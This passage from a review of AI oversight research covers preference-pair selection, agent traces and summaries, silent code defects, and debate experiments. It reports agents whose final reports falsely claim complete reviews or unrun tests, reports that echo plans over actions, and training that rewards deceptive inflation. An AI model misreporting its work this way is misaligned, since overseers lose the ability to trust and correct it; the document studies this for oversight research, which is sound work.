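| Four-legged robot walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot running | 25% | 29% |

Half of the guesses would be wrong on average, so these figures imply error rates of 32% to 38% for disagreement and 26% to 36% for the new method. The improvement was large for the two-legged robots but small for the four-legged one.

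This evaluator compared the total rewards of the full attempts containing the clips. If two attempts ended with similar scores, it would choose roughly at random between a clip of a robot running and a clip of one lying on its back, although a person would find that pair easy to judge. The table also leaves out random selection, so it doesn't show that disagreement selects harder pairs than chance would. Mu and colleagues used disagreement for three of the rival methods in their main experiments because it performed best among the existing selection rules.

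*CLARIFY* (2025) presents another method for avoiding ambiguous pairs. Its simulated evaluator could clearly tell apart the two clips in 47% to 76% of the selected pairs, depending on the task. In a small test, human labellers gave 20 answers in each of three runs and could skip unclear pairs. They could answer more of the pairs selected by this method than by the methods it was compared with, and their answers were more accurate.

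Skipping a pair of clips stops people from guessing, but they still spend time watching it, and the program gets no information that the clips were about equally good. Skipping also raises measured accuracy, because the hardest pairs drop out of the calculation. A fair comparison therefore needs both the accuracy and the share of pairs skipped.

Making clips more distinct may conflict with Hu and colleagues' advice to choose them from an agent's recent behaviour. Late in training, the agent's recent attempts probably resemble one another, so the most relevant pairs may also be the hardest to judge.

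### Pairs that researchers add

Researchers can also choose pairs to help a particular method. For the delivery-game experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues listed every possible three-move segment and combined them into nearly 30 million pairs. They then sampled pairs that covered a range of differences in reward and position.

This first batch produced 1,437 usable preferences, from which the partial-return method learned to drive much worse than at random.

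The choice of pairs caused the problem. Both segments in a first-batch pair always had the same number of moves that didn't end the game, so the partial-return method couldn't learn from the answers whether moving lost or earned points.

Knox and colleagues therefore collected a second batch. In some of the new pairs, only one van reached an end of the game. In others, both vans reached the same end after different numbers of moves.

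Suppose one van makes its delivery on its first move and earns 50 points. Another delivers on its third move and loses a point on each of the first two, so it earns 48. If those two moves each earned a point instead, it would earn 52. The program can therefore learn from a preference for the earlier delivery that moving loses points.

When the researchers removed only the pairs in which a segment ended early, the partial-return method's score fell to exactly what it had been without the second batch. Whether the method worked at all therefore depended on a small part of the data. The second batch made up about a fifth of the final dataset (375 of 1,812 preferences by subtraction, although the paper also gives the number as 311).

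The added pairs help only because the method assumes that nothing after the delivery has any value. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people may not share this assumption. Someone might prefer an early delivery because the van can then start another job, and the program would wrongly infer that they dislike driving.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues included similar pairs in their follow-up study for the same reason. In 72 of the 500 pairs prepared for the experiments on training and question wording, one segment ended early. In the training experiment, every group judged the same 500 pairs, so differences between the groups can't come from the selection. Each question-wording group had only nine people, so it judged at most 450 pairs.

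In the experiment that displayed scores beside the segments, the groups judged different pairs. The researchers again collected two batches, but in different proportions for each group:

| Group | First batch | Second batch | Second batch's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw partial return | 1,359 | 1,173 | 46% |
| Saw regret | 1,501 | 1,030 | 41% |
| Saw neither | 1,418 | 375 | 21% |

If the comparison between groups included both batches, some of the apparent effect of displaying scores could come from the groups judging different kinds of pairs. The training experiment doesn't have this problem, so it supports the broader conclusion that people's answers can be influenced.

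### When a dataset's selection rule is unknown

Knox and colleagues reported the results with and without the second batch, which shows how much it mattered. Someone with only the full dataset might conclude that partial return works nearly as well as regret when there are enough answers, while someone with only the first batch might conclude that partial return is useless. Neither could tell from the answers alone that the choice of pairs was responsible for the result.

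Published error rates depend partly on how many of the pairs were near-ties. Suppose an evaluator is right on 55% of near-ties and 95% of clear differences. They will be right 63% of the time if 80% of the pairs are near-ties and the rest are clear differences, but 87% of the time if only 20% are near-ties. Without knowing how researchers chose the pairs, we can't tell whether one group of evaluators is better than another or just had easier pairs.

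How clips are chosen also affects studies of clip length. If people make fewer mistakes with three-second clips than with one-second clips, the extra footage may have helped them. But if a program chose pairs separately for each length, the longer clips in each pair may simply have been less alike.

Researchers could check for this by adding some randomly chosen pairs to the set people judge and reporting the results for those pairs separately. The random pairs should come from several stages of training, because early clips may show mostly falls and later ones mostly competent walking.

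## Agent logs too long to read, and summaries written by the agent

An AI agent that shops online or writes software leaves a *trace*, a step-by-step log of its actions. Few people want to read all of it, so they usually rely on a summary, often one that the agent wrote. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

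The studies used Magentic-UI, whose agent operates a web browser. Its trace contains the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent while it worked. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong at the end |
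|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much annual aquarium passes would save a family | 12 | 10 |

Most of the errors were small. In the failed pizza order, the participant had asked for extra dishes. The trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

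These figures measure what the participant and the agent achieved together, not how often participants missed errors. A participant who noticed the estimated price but couldn't correct it still counts as wrong. The researchers also marked generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

### Three designs for a summary

In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. The researchers made the summaries by hand, so the results don't depend on how well a program could write them.

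- *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes connected by arrows.
- *Citation* explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- *Specification* listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
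|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 errors caught out of 23. Each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the errors in Specification may have been easier to catch than those in the other designs. For some tasks, the researchers decided to accept "insufficient information" as a correct judgment after seeing participants choose it.

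The participants' explanations are more useful than the ranking. Many who approved a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent opened the right website and looked up a price without showing that it read the wrong line.

Specification drew attention to the result instead, but some participants found it hard to connect the checklist to what the agent had done. Participants consulted the full trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation, so some of Specification's advantage may come from the extra reading. On average, they ranked the full trace best of the four for checking an answer and last for how much they liked using it.

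### Faster checking without fewer missed errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Participants could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

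| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

*Hedges' g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so we can compare effects measured in seconds with effects on ratings. It includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. For the time to catch an error, the averages differ by 41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds, which gives 0.67. The correction reduces this to 0.65, and the minus sign in the reported value means people were faster with the new interface. By the researchers' cutoffs, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large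 one.

People judged 37 of the 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the old one. The published averages also imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgments came from people no longer rejecting good answers. So the new interface helped people catch errors faster but did not help them catch more, and they felt surer about the 11 they missed.

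Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have caused some of that confidence, because the new interface showed a prominent green tick for requirements that the trace wrongly listed as complete.

With 12 participants, all of these effects are uncertain. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and only barely. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 22 missed errors as independent even though they came from at most 12 people. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study can't show that the interface has no effect on accuracy. A study in which 12 people each try two versions has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.9 standard deviations, and would usually miss an effect half that size.

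Small samples are better for showing that a mistake happens, and how, than for measuring how often it happens. If the 12 aquarium attempts were a random sample, 10 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 52% to 98%.

An even smaller study seems more encouraging. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people answer questions about traces using either a new interface or an existing one. With the new interface, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%, although one very low score on the existing interface widened the accuracy gap.

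Their quiz questions were about facts in the trace, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced, and came with guidance on where to look. Someone checking the aquarium answer has to work out what to look for, with nothing to prompt them to check whether the agent ever found the child's price.

### Errors in code that passes its tests

People also miss errors in work short enough to read in full. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, each requiring a single function. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the provided tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, an error the tests did not catch.

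Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that code could pass the tests without meeting every requirement. They still fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance by adding approved charges and subtracting refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task did not necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should then have been zero. The table shows how much progress participants made on each silent defect.

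| Stage reached | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the tests provided | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes one defect in each round that a participant fixed in another way. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

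Participants may have done better in the second round because they were more vigilant than usual. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. Average confidence on tasks with silent defects barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

Participants may also have checked more carefully right after seeing a failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

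The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Experience also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but each of those groups had only six or seven people.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This gap doesn't show that more time would have led people to find more defects, because repairing a defect takes time, as does careful checking.

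Participants could see the requirements and all of the code, so neither context truncation nor the length of a trace explains these misses. Shortening a long log to a readable length would not solve this problem.

### Oversight before and during a task

People can also supervise agents before the work is finished. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and identified four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

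Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four strategies with 48 participants whose agents worked on live websites. The strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people encountered than whether they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success at intervening to the same extent.

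Chen and colleagues also found that stepping in depended on whether people could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgment. The aquarium prices were a similar case. The participants could have stopped the agent when it made up a price, but half of those given a made-up price did not notice.

### How much of the work a report mentions

Developers returning to a coding agent after it has finished often read its final message first. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such messages with logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. The software around the agent records these calls automatically, so the agent does not write the log.

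On average, a final report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. The percentage is low mostly because the reports are short. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. "I updated all twelve pages" counts as one action even if the log contains twelve edits.

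Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also estimated that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log from the report alone. They used a language model as the reader and had it list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading, editing or running commands. Its lists had an average F1 score of 0.20, a measure that penalises both missing and invented actions.

Length also limits this score. If a report implies four actions and all four appear in a log of 59 actions, the report's F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13. A developer who knows how coding agents usually work might guess more of the log, but the researchers told the model not to fill gaps with plausible actions.

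### Reports that resemble the plan

An agent often states a plan before it starts. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the final report is closer to that plan or to what the agent did. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types. They then calculated how much of the report's sequence appears in the same order in the plan, and subtracted how much of it appears in the same order in the log.

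Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It reads and edits the file but never runs the test, and its report mentions all three steps. All of the report matches the plan, but only two thirds of it matches the log, so the score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

Across the 2,327 sessions with a usable plan, log and report, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). The correlation was almost as strong when the researchers controlled for the lengths of all three sequences.

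The measurement method may account for some of the relationship between an agent departing from its plan and writing a report closer to the plan than to the log. A log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly, so the agent will appear to have done both. Controlling for length doesn't remove this effect. The comparison also uses only broad types of action, so a report can match the log well and still be wrong about which file the agent edited.

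### The validation that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first used simple rules to match claims in the reports with the logs, such as looking for the same file name in both. They then used a language model to check whether anything in the log supported the claims that the rules couldn't match. To test the model, they judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its answers.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
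|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the hand coding agreed on 56% of the claims, with a kappa of only 0.185. The model's errors systematically favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the hand coding rejected, and rejected only 7 that the hand coding accepted.

One rejected claim was an agent's report that "All tests pass", although the log showed only searches through the test files. Another agent reported sending its changes to a shared copy of the project, but the log contained no command to do so.

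The researchers published the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support but drew no conclusions from it. The 63 claims they rejected by hand don't give a fair estimate of that share either, because they came from claims that simple matching couldn't settle.

They argue that the failed check doesn't undermine the one-in-eleven figure, because a lenient model would make reports seem more complete than they are. That is mostly right, although seven of the model's errors would make reports seem less complete. A separate check of how well the model extracted plans from the agents' messages met the standard they had set in advance.

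### Whether reports leave out what matters

A good summary should leave out most actions. If an agent reads 40 files to find one bug, the developer wants to know about the bug. A report describing all 59 actions in a typical session would be little better than the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that reports must be much shorter than logs, but their measure gives every action equal weight, so it can't show whether the omissions matter.

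In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions. The share of actions a report includes is therefore little help in telling which code needs correcting.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it uses a task in which certain omissions clearly matter. Twelve AI models worked as agents that had to review a set of files, some of which contained planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final report was misleading because it either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. These figures imply that about 55% of all reports were misleading.

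Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. A developer needs to know whether the agent skipped any files, but doesn't need a list of the ones it read. In these runs, one extra sentence in the report would have supplied that information.

Some important omissions date back to the start of the work. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a language model annotated 95 failed runs by groups of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of them.

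In 41 of those 68 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. An agent that overlooks evidence while working will probably also leave it out of its summary, even if the agent is trying to be accurate.

No human checked these annotations, though the model placed the error within one step of existing human labels in 59% of the runs that had them. All the runs had failed, so they don't show how often a log that looks fine contains unused evidence of an error.

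A reviewer who checks a few random log entries may easily miss a rare error, as with false claims in long summaries. Random checks are even less useful when the problem is something the agent didn't do. If the agent claims it ran the tests but never did, no single entry will show this. The reviewer has to search the log for the action that would support the claim. Evaluators of story summaries had the same difficulty with invented events.

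### Training on what evaluators can see

Incomplete information causes further problems when developers use people's judgments to train the agent. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges each attempt by its expected value under that belief. The training program treats the judgments as if the evaluator had seen everything.

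Suppose a cleaning robot has ten minutes to clean a room, and the evaluator judges the result from a photograph that doesn't show the floor under the furniture. Cleaning the visible floor is worth 4 points, or 5 if the robot also polishes it. Cleaning under the furniture is worth another 4 points but leaves no time for polishing. When the visible floor looks clean, the evaluator thinks there is a 75% chance that the hidden floor is clean too, so they add 3 points for it.

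| What the robot does | True value | Value to the evaluator | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the whole floor | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleans and polishes the visible floor | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 | 0 |

The evaluator rates polishing one point higher, although it is worth three points less. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that one-point lead means the evaluator will choose polishing 73% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will score polishing higher, and the robot will learn to polish. The evaluator's assumption about the hidden floor may have been reasonable for most robots, but it is always wrong for the robot this training produces.

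Lang and colleagues prove that this happens even with unlimited answers, as long as what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened. Training favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator. If that behaviour isn't actually the best, it must have at least one of two faults, and the polishing robot has both. It may lead the evaluator to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best behaviour, which the researchers call *deceptive inflation*. Or it may sacrifice real value to avoid being underestimated, which they call *overjustification*.

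Despite the word "deceptive", neither fault requires the AI to intend anything. The robot could learn to polish simply because polishing received higher scores.

The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the robot behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. They would then know that this robot never cleans under the furniture, whatever the photograph shows. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

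A more practical approach is to tell the training program what the evaluator can't see and what they assume about it. This improved the results in small experiments. Sometimes the program can then calculate the true value of every outcome, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best, but in other cases the evaluator's answers don't contain enough information to do this.

In the robot example, the evaluator adds the same 3 points to both photographs, so those points cancel out in the comparison. Even a program that accounts for the 75% assumption can't infer from the comparison how much the evaluator cares about the hidden floor. If a third photograph showed a clean floor under the sofa, the evaluator would give that floor its full 4 points instead of 3, and the program could calculate the floor's value from the difference.

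The shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate feedback is a practical example of a similar problem, although the feedback came from a language model, not people.

Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out the case where an agent writes its own report. They assume that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the AI says. For example, a robot can change how a floor looks, but it doesn't take the photograph the evaluator sees or write the caption. When evaluators judge a coding agent by its final message, training can change the message as well as the code, and the agent may learn to write a more reassuring message more easily than it learns to write better code.

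## Excerpts chosen by the people or systems being judged

An AI agent that writes its own report can get things wrong or leave things out. If it could only pick excerpts from its log, it couldn't invent anything, but it could still pick the flattering ones. Researchers have tested whether evaluators can find the truth from such excerpts, usually by letting an opponent choose some too.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a person, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their first experiment, an image classifier took the person's place and had to recognise a handwritten digit from four or six pixels. They had trained the classifier on randomly chosen pixels that contained part of the digit.

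Two programs had access to the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. They could choose any pixel with ink on it but couldn't alter it.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, ten possible digits | Debaters' pixels, ten possible digits | Debaters' pixels, two claimed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
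| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues' main result is the increase from the first column of percentages to the last, but both the way pixels are chosen and the classifier's task change between those columns. In the first column, the pixels are random and the classifier picks from ten digits. In the last, the debaters choose the pixels after each has named a digit, and the classifier only decides which of those two digits is more likely.

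The middle column keeps all ten digits, so it's the fairer comparison. The debaters' pixels still raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, even though one debater chose half of them to mislead the judge.

The two-digit version gave the liar more chances to win than it might seem, because the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them fooled the classifier. Naming a digit in advance still hurt the liar a lot, because it could no longer switch from one wrong digit to another as pixels were revealed.

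Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 fits almost entirely inside an 8, so most of its pixels are consistent with both. The honest debater could have disproved the 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed only pixels with ink. The important evidence was that something was missing, as it is when a coding agent never ran a test.

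### Why an opponent makes excerpts more informative

If the liar alone chose all six pixels shown from an image of a 5, it could pick six that an 8 would also contain. The evaluator would not know what the other pixels looked like.

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a story contains clues about who stole a necklace, each rated for strength from 0 to 10. The clues against the real thief are rated 9, 7 and 6, and those against an innocent man 5, 5 and 4. An adviser who wants to blame the innocent man quotes only the three clues against him. They look reasonably convincing, and the evaluator can't tell whether the story contains anything stronger. If an opposing adviser can also quote from the story, the evaluator sees the clue rated 9 as well.

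A judge can learn about evidence that isn't shown if an opponent could reveal it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If one player falsely says a spot is green, the other can reveal that pixel and win. A player who doesn't challenge the claim has more or less admitted it's true. Irving and colleagues say lying was extremely difficult in this game, but they had only played it informally.

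Debate depends on the truth having better evidence and on the honest debater finding it. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test in each setting. They also stress that debaters must not be able to fake what they reveal. Two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin.

### Quotations from a story

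The main human experiments all use hard questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question has one correct and one incorrect answer, and someone argues for each answer.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers each wrote a short argument for one answer and picked one to three quotations to support it. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could search the whole story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

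The quotations helped, but the arguments did not. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same research group added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment, but the arguments still did not help.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from evaluators. Debaters, most of them from a university debating team, could reveal up to 250 characters of it per turn, and the software marked these excerpts as genuine. For comparison, some evaluators questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

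In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with the language model GPT-4-Turbo. A program checked the model's quotations against the story, and the researchers told evaluators to trust only those that matched.

| Study | Access to the story | Who chose the quotations | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in comparison groups |
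|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | Hired writers | 68–72% | Story and quotations 72–74%, story only 63–70% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to 5 minutes | Hired writers | 72% | Story and quotations 75% |
| Michael and colleagues | None | Human debaters | 84% | Single adviser 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | None | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | Single adviser 78%, no help 60% |

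The ranges in the first row cover three ways of choosing the wrong answer. In the two-round study, evaluators declined to answer about 7% of the time, so those percentages would be higher if they had been forced to choose.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and both sides' best quotations. Michael and Khan tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one for someone who has neither the story nor the quotations. Parrish and colleagues did not test a single adviser, and their one-round study supports the idea that excerpts chosen by opponents are useful.

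*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three reasons that Michael and colleagues gave for their different result: their debates were longer, evaluators couldn't read the story at all, and evaluators could ask questions. The last reason now looks doubtful, because Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not evaluators could question the debaters. Khan and colleagues' debates also stopped after three rounds. Access to the story is therefore the most likely of the three reasons, since someone who can search the story depends less on what debaters choose to show.

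In Michael and colleagues' study, evaluators made more mistakes with a single adviser than with debaters, even though single advisers revealed more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5% for debaters). The amount of text that evaluators saw therefore can't explain why debate worked better.

When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, evaluators believed the adviser 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes with single advisers, the evaluator failed to get key evidence from an adviser who was hiding it. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater didn't use important evidence (46% of mistakes). Each of these percentages comes from only about 25 mistakes.

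The ten-point advantage for debate that Michael and colleagues found is also less certain than it looks (p = 0.04). They added the single-adviser condition several months into the study, when the mix of participants had changed. Khan and colleagues provide stronger evidence, since they found about the same advantage with different evaluators and with AI debaters.

AI debaters don't automatically produce that advantage. When Michael and colleagues used an earlier version of GPT-4, evaluators were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. The model quoted less than half as much new text per turn as people did, and it was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the single adviser, evaluators were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% if it argued for the right one.

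Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. With simulated evaluators, judgments became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when single advisers were. Skill may help an honest debater find the decisive quotation and help a lone liar avoid it, which would explain both results. But when human evaluators got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

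The number of quotations can mislead people too. In Parrish and colleagues' one-round study, each extra quotation made crowd workers 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, or 4.2 points when they also saw arguments. A debater could exploit this by adding weak quotations.

### An adviser who is usually right

A real AI system probably gives the right answer more than half the time, which makes a single adviser look better. Michael and colleagues' figures imply that evaluators were right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest and 60% when it wasn't. If advisers were honest 90% of the time and evaluators trusted them as much as before, overall accuracy would be about 85%, slightly better than the 84% for debate.

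But those mistakes would be systematic, because they would occur mostly on questions where the adviser argues for something false. A system trained on the evaluators' answers could learn which false claims they tend to accept.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested an adviser of this kind. They recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which got 75% of the questions right on its own. Participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half read its arguments for both answers before chatting with it, and the other half went straight to the chat.

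Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Someone checking for the model's mistakes therefore needs to see the opposing argument, but might as well trust the model if the only goal is high average accuracy.

### Debates without a hidden text

Evaluators can't always check a quotation against a source. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge unfamiliar claims about science and technology, such as whether mirror life raises safety concerns. Each participant chose an answer before and after reading one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debaters wrote up to 100 words per turn for three turns and had no hidden story to quote from.

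| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was significant (p = 0.028). But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the groups' final accuracies differ less than their changes do. An accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than guessing. People reached far higher accuracy in the studies with checked quotations, though those studies used different questions, debaters and evaluators.

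Khan and colleagues expected debate to need evidence that evaluators can trust. They point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

Simulated evaluators don't reliably substitute for people in judging debates. In Khan and colleagues' study, people got 88% of debates right and simulated evaluators got 76%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, people got 70.1% right, while language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs got 78.5%.

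### Lessons chosen by the teacher

When people choose the excerpts they are judged on, often nobody chooses excerpts for the other side. Ho and Kane (2013), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, studied this situation in Hillsborough County, Florida. Headteachers and other teachers watched videos of lessons by 67 volunteers and scored them on a four-point scale. The 129 observers gave 24 scores each, more than 3,000 in total.

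Teachers scored higher on average when they chose their own videos, but their ranking stayed much the same. The better teachers' best lessons were better than the weaker teachers'.

Brookings' *Using video to make classroom observations more fair, more helpful* describes a later randomised trial, with 347 teachers and 108 administrators, that also let teachers choose which recorded lessons to submit. They recorded 13 lessons on average, according to THE Journal's *Teacher-Controlled Video Observations Improve Teacher Assessment Process* (2015). Teachers who did better in the lessons they submitted also tended to do better in the ones they held back.

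Lessons that teachers choose themselves may be good enough for deciding which teachers need the most help. They're much less suitable for deciding whether a teacher meets a fixed standard, unless the standard allows for this selection.

Ho and Kane also looked at *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between teachers rather than the particular lesson or observer, and wanted it to be at least 0.65. The MET project's research summary, *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013), reports that scores varied more between observers than between lessons. Adding a second observer therefore raised reliability significantly more than having the same observer score another lesson.

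It also suggests that having extra observers watch only part of a lesson could be a cheap way to increase reliability. To see why, suppose that differences between teachers contribute 1 unit of variance to the scores, differences between observers 0.6 and differences between lessons 0.2. Suppose also that watching only half a lesson doubles the variance from lessons to 0.4 but leaves the other two unchanged.

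| Observation | Total viewing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One observer, one lesson | 1 lesson | 0.56 |
| One observer, two lessons | 2 lessons | 0.59 |
| Two observers, one lesson each | 2 lessons | 0.71 |
| Two observers, half a lesson each | 1 lesson | 0.67 |

With these invented numbers, having two people each watch half a lesson works better than having one person watch two whole lessons. The advantage would shrink if observers disagreed more about half-lessons, for example because one saw only the part where pupils worked quietly.

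Ho and Kane found that observers' good or bad impressions from a teacher's first few videos tended to carry over into their scores for later ones, which is another reason not to rely on a single observer. A teacher who controls the order of the videos could take advantage of this by putting the best lesson first.

### When the best of several tells you more

A lesson the teacher picks can tell an observer more than a random one. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) work out when this happens. They compare whether someone would make better decisions using the highest results from a larger set or the same number of random results.

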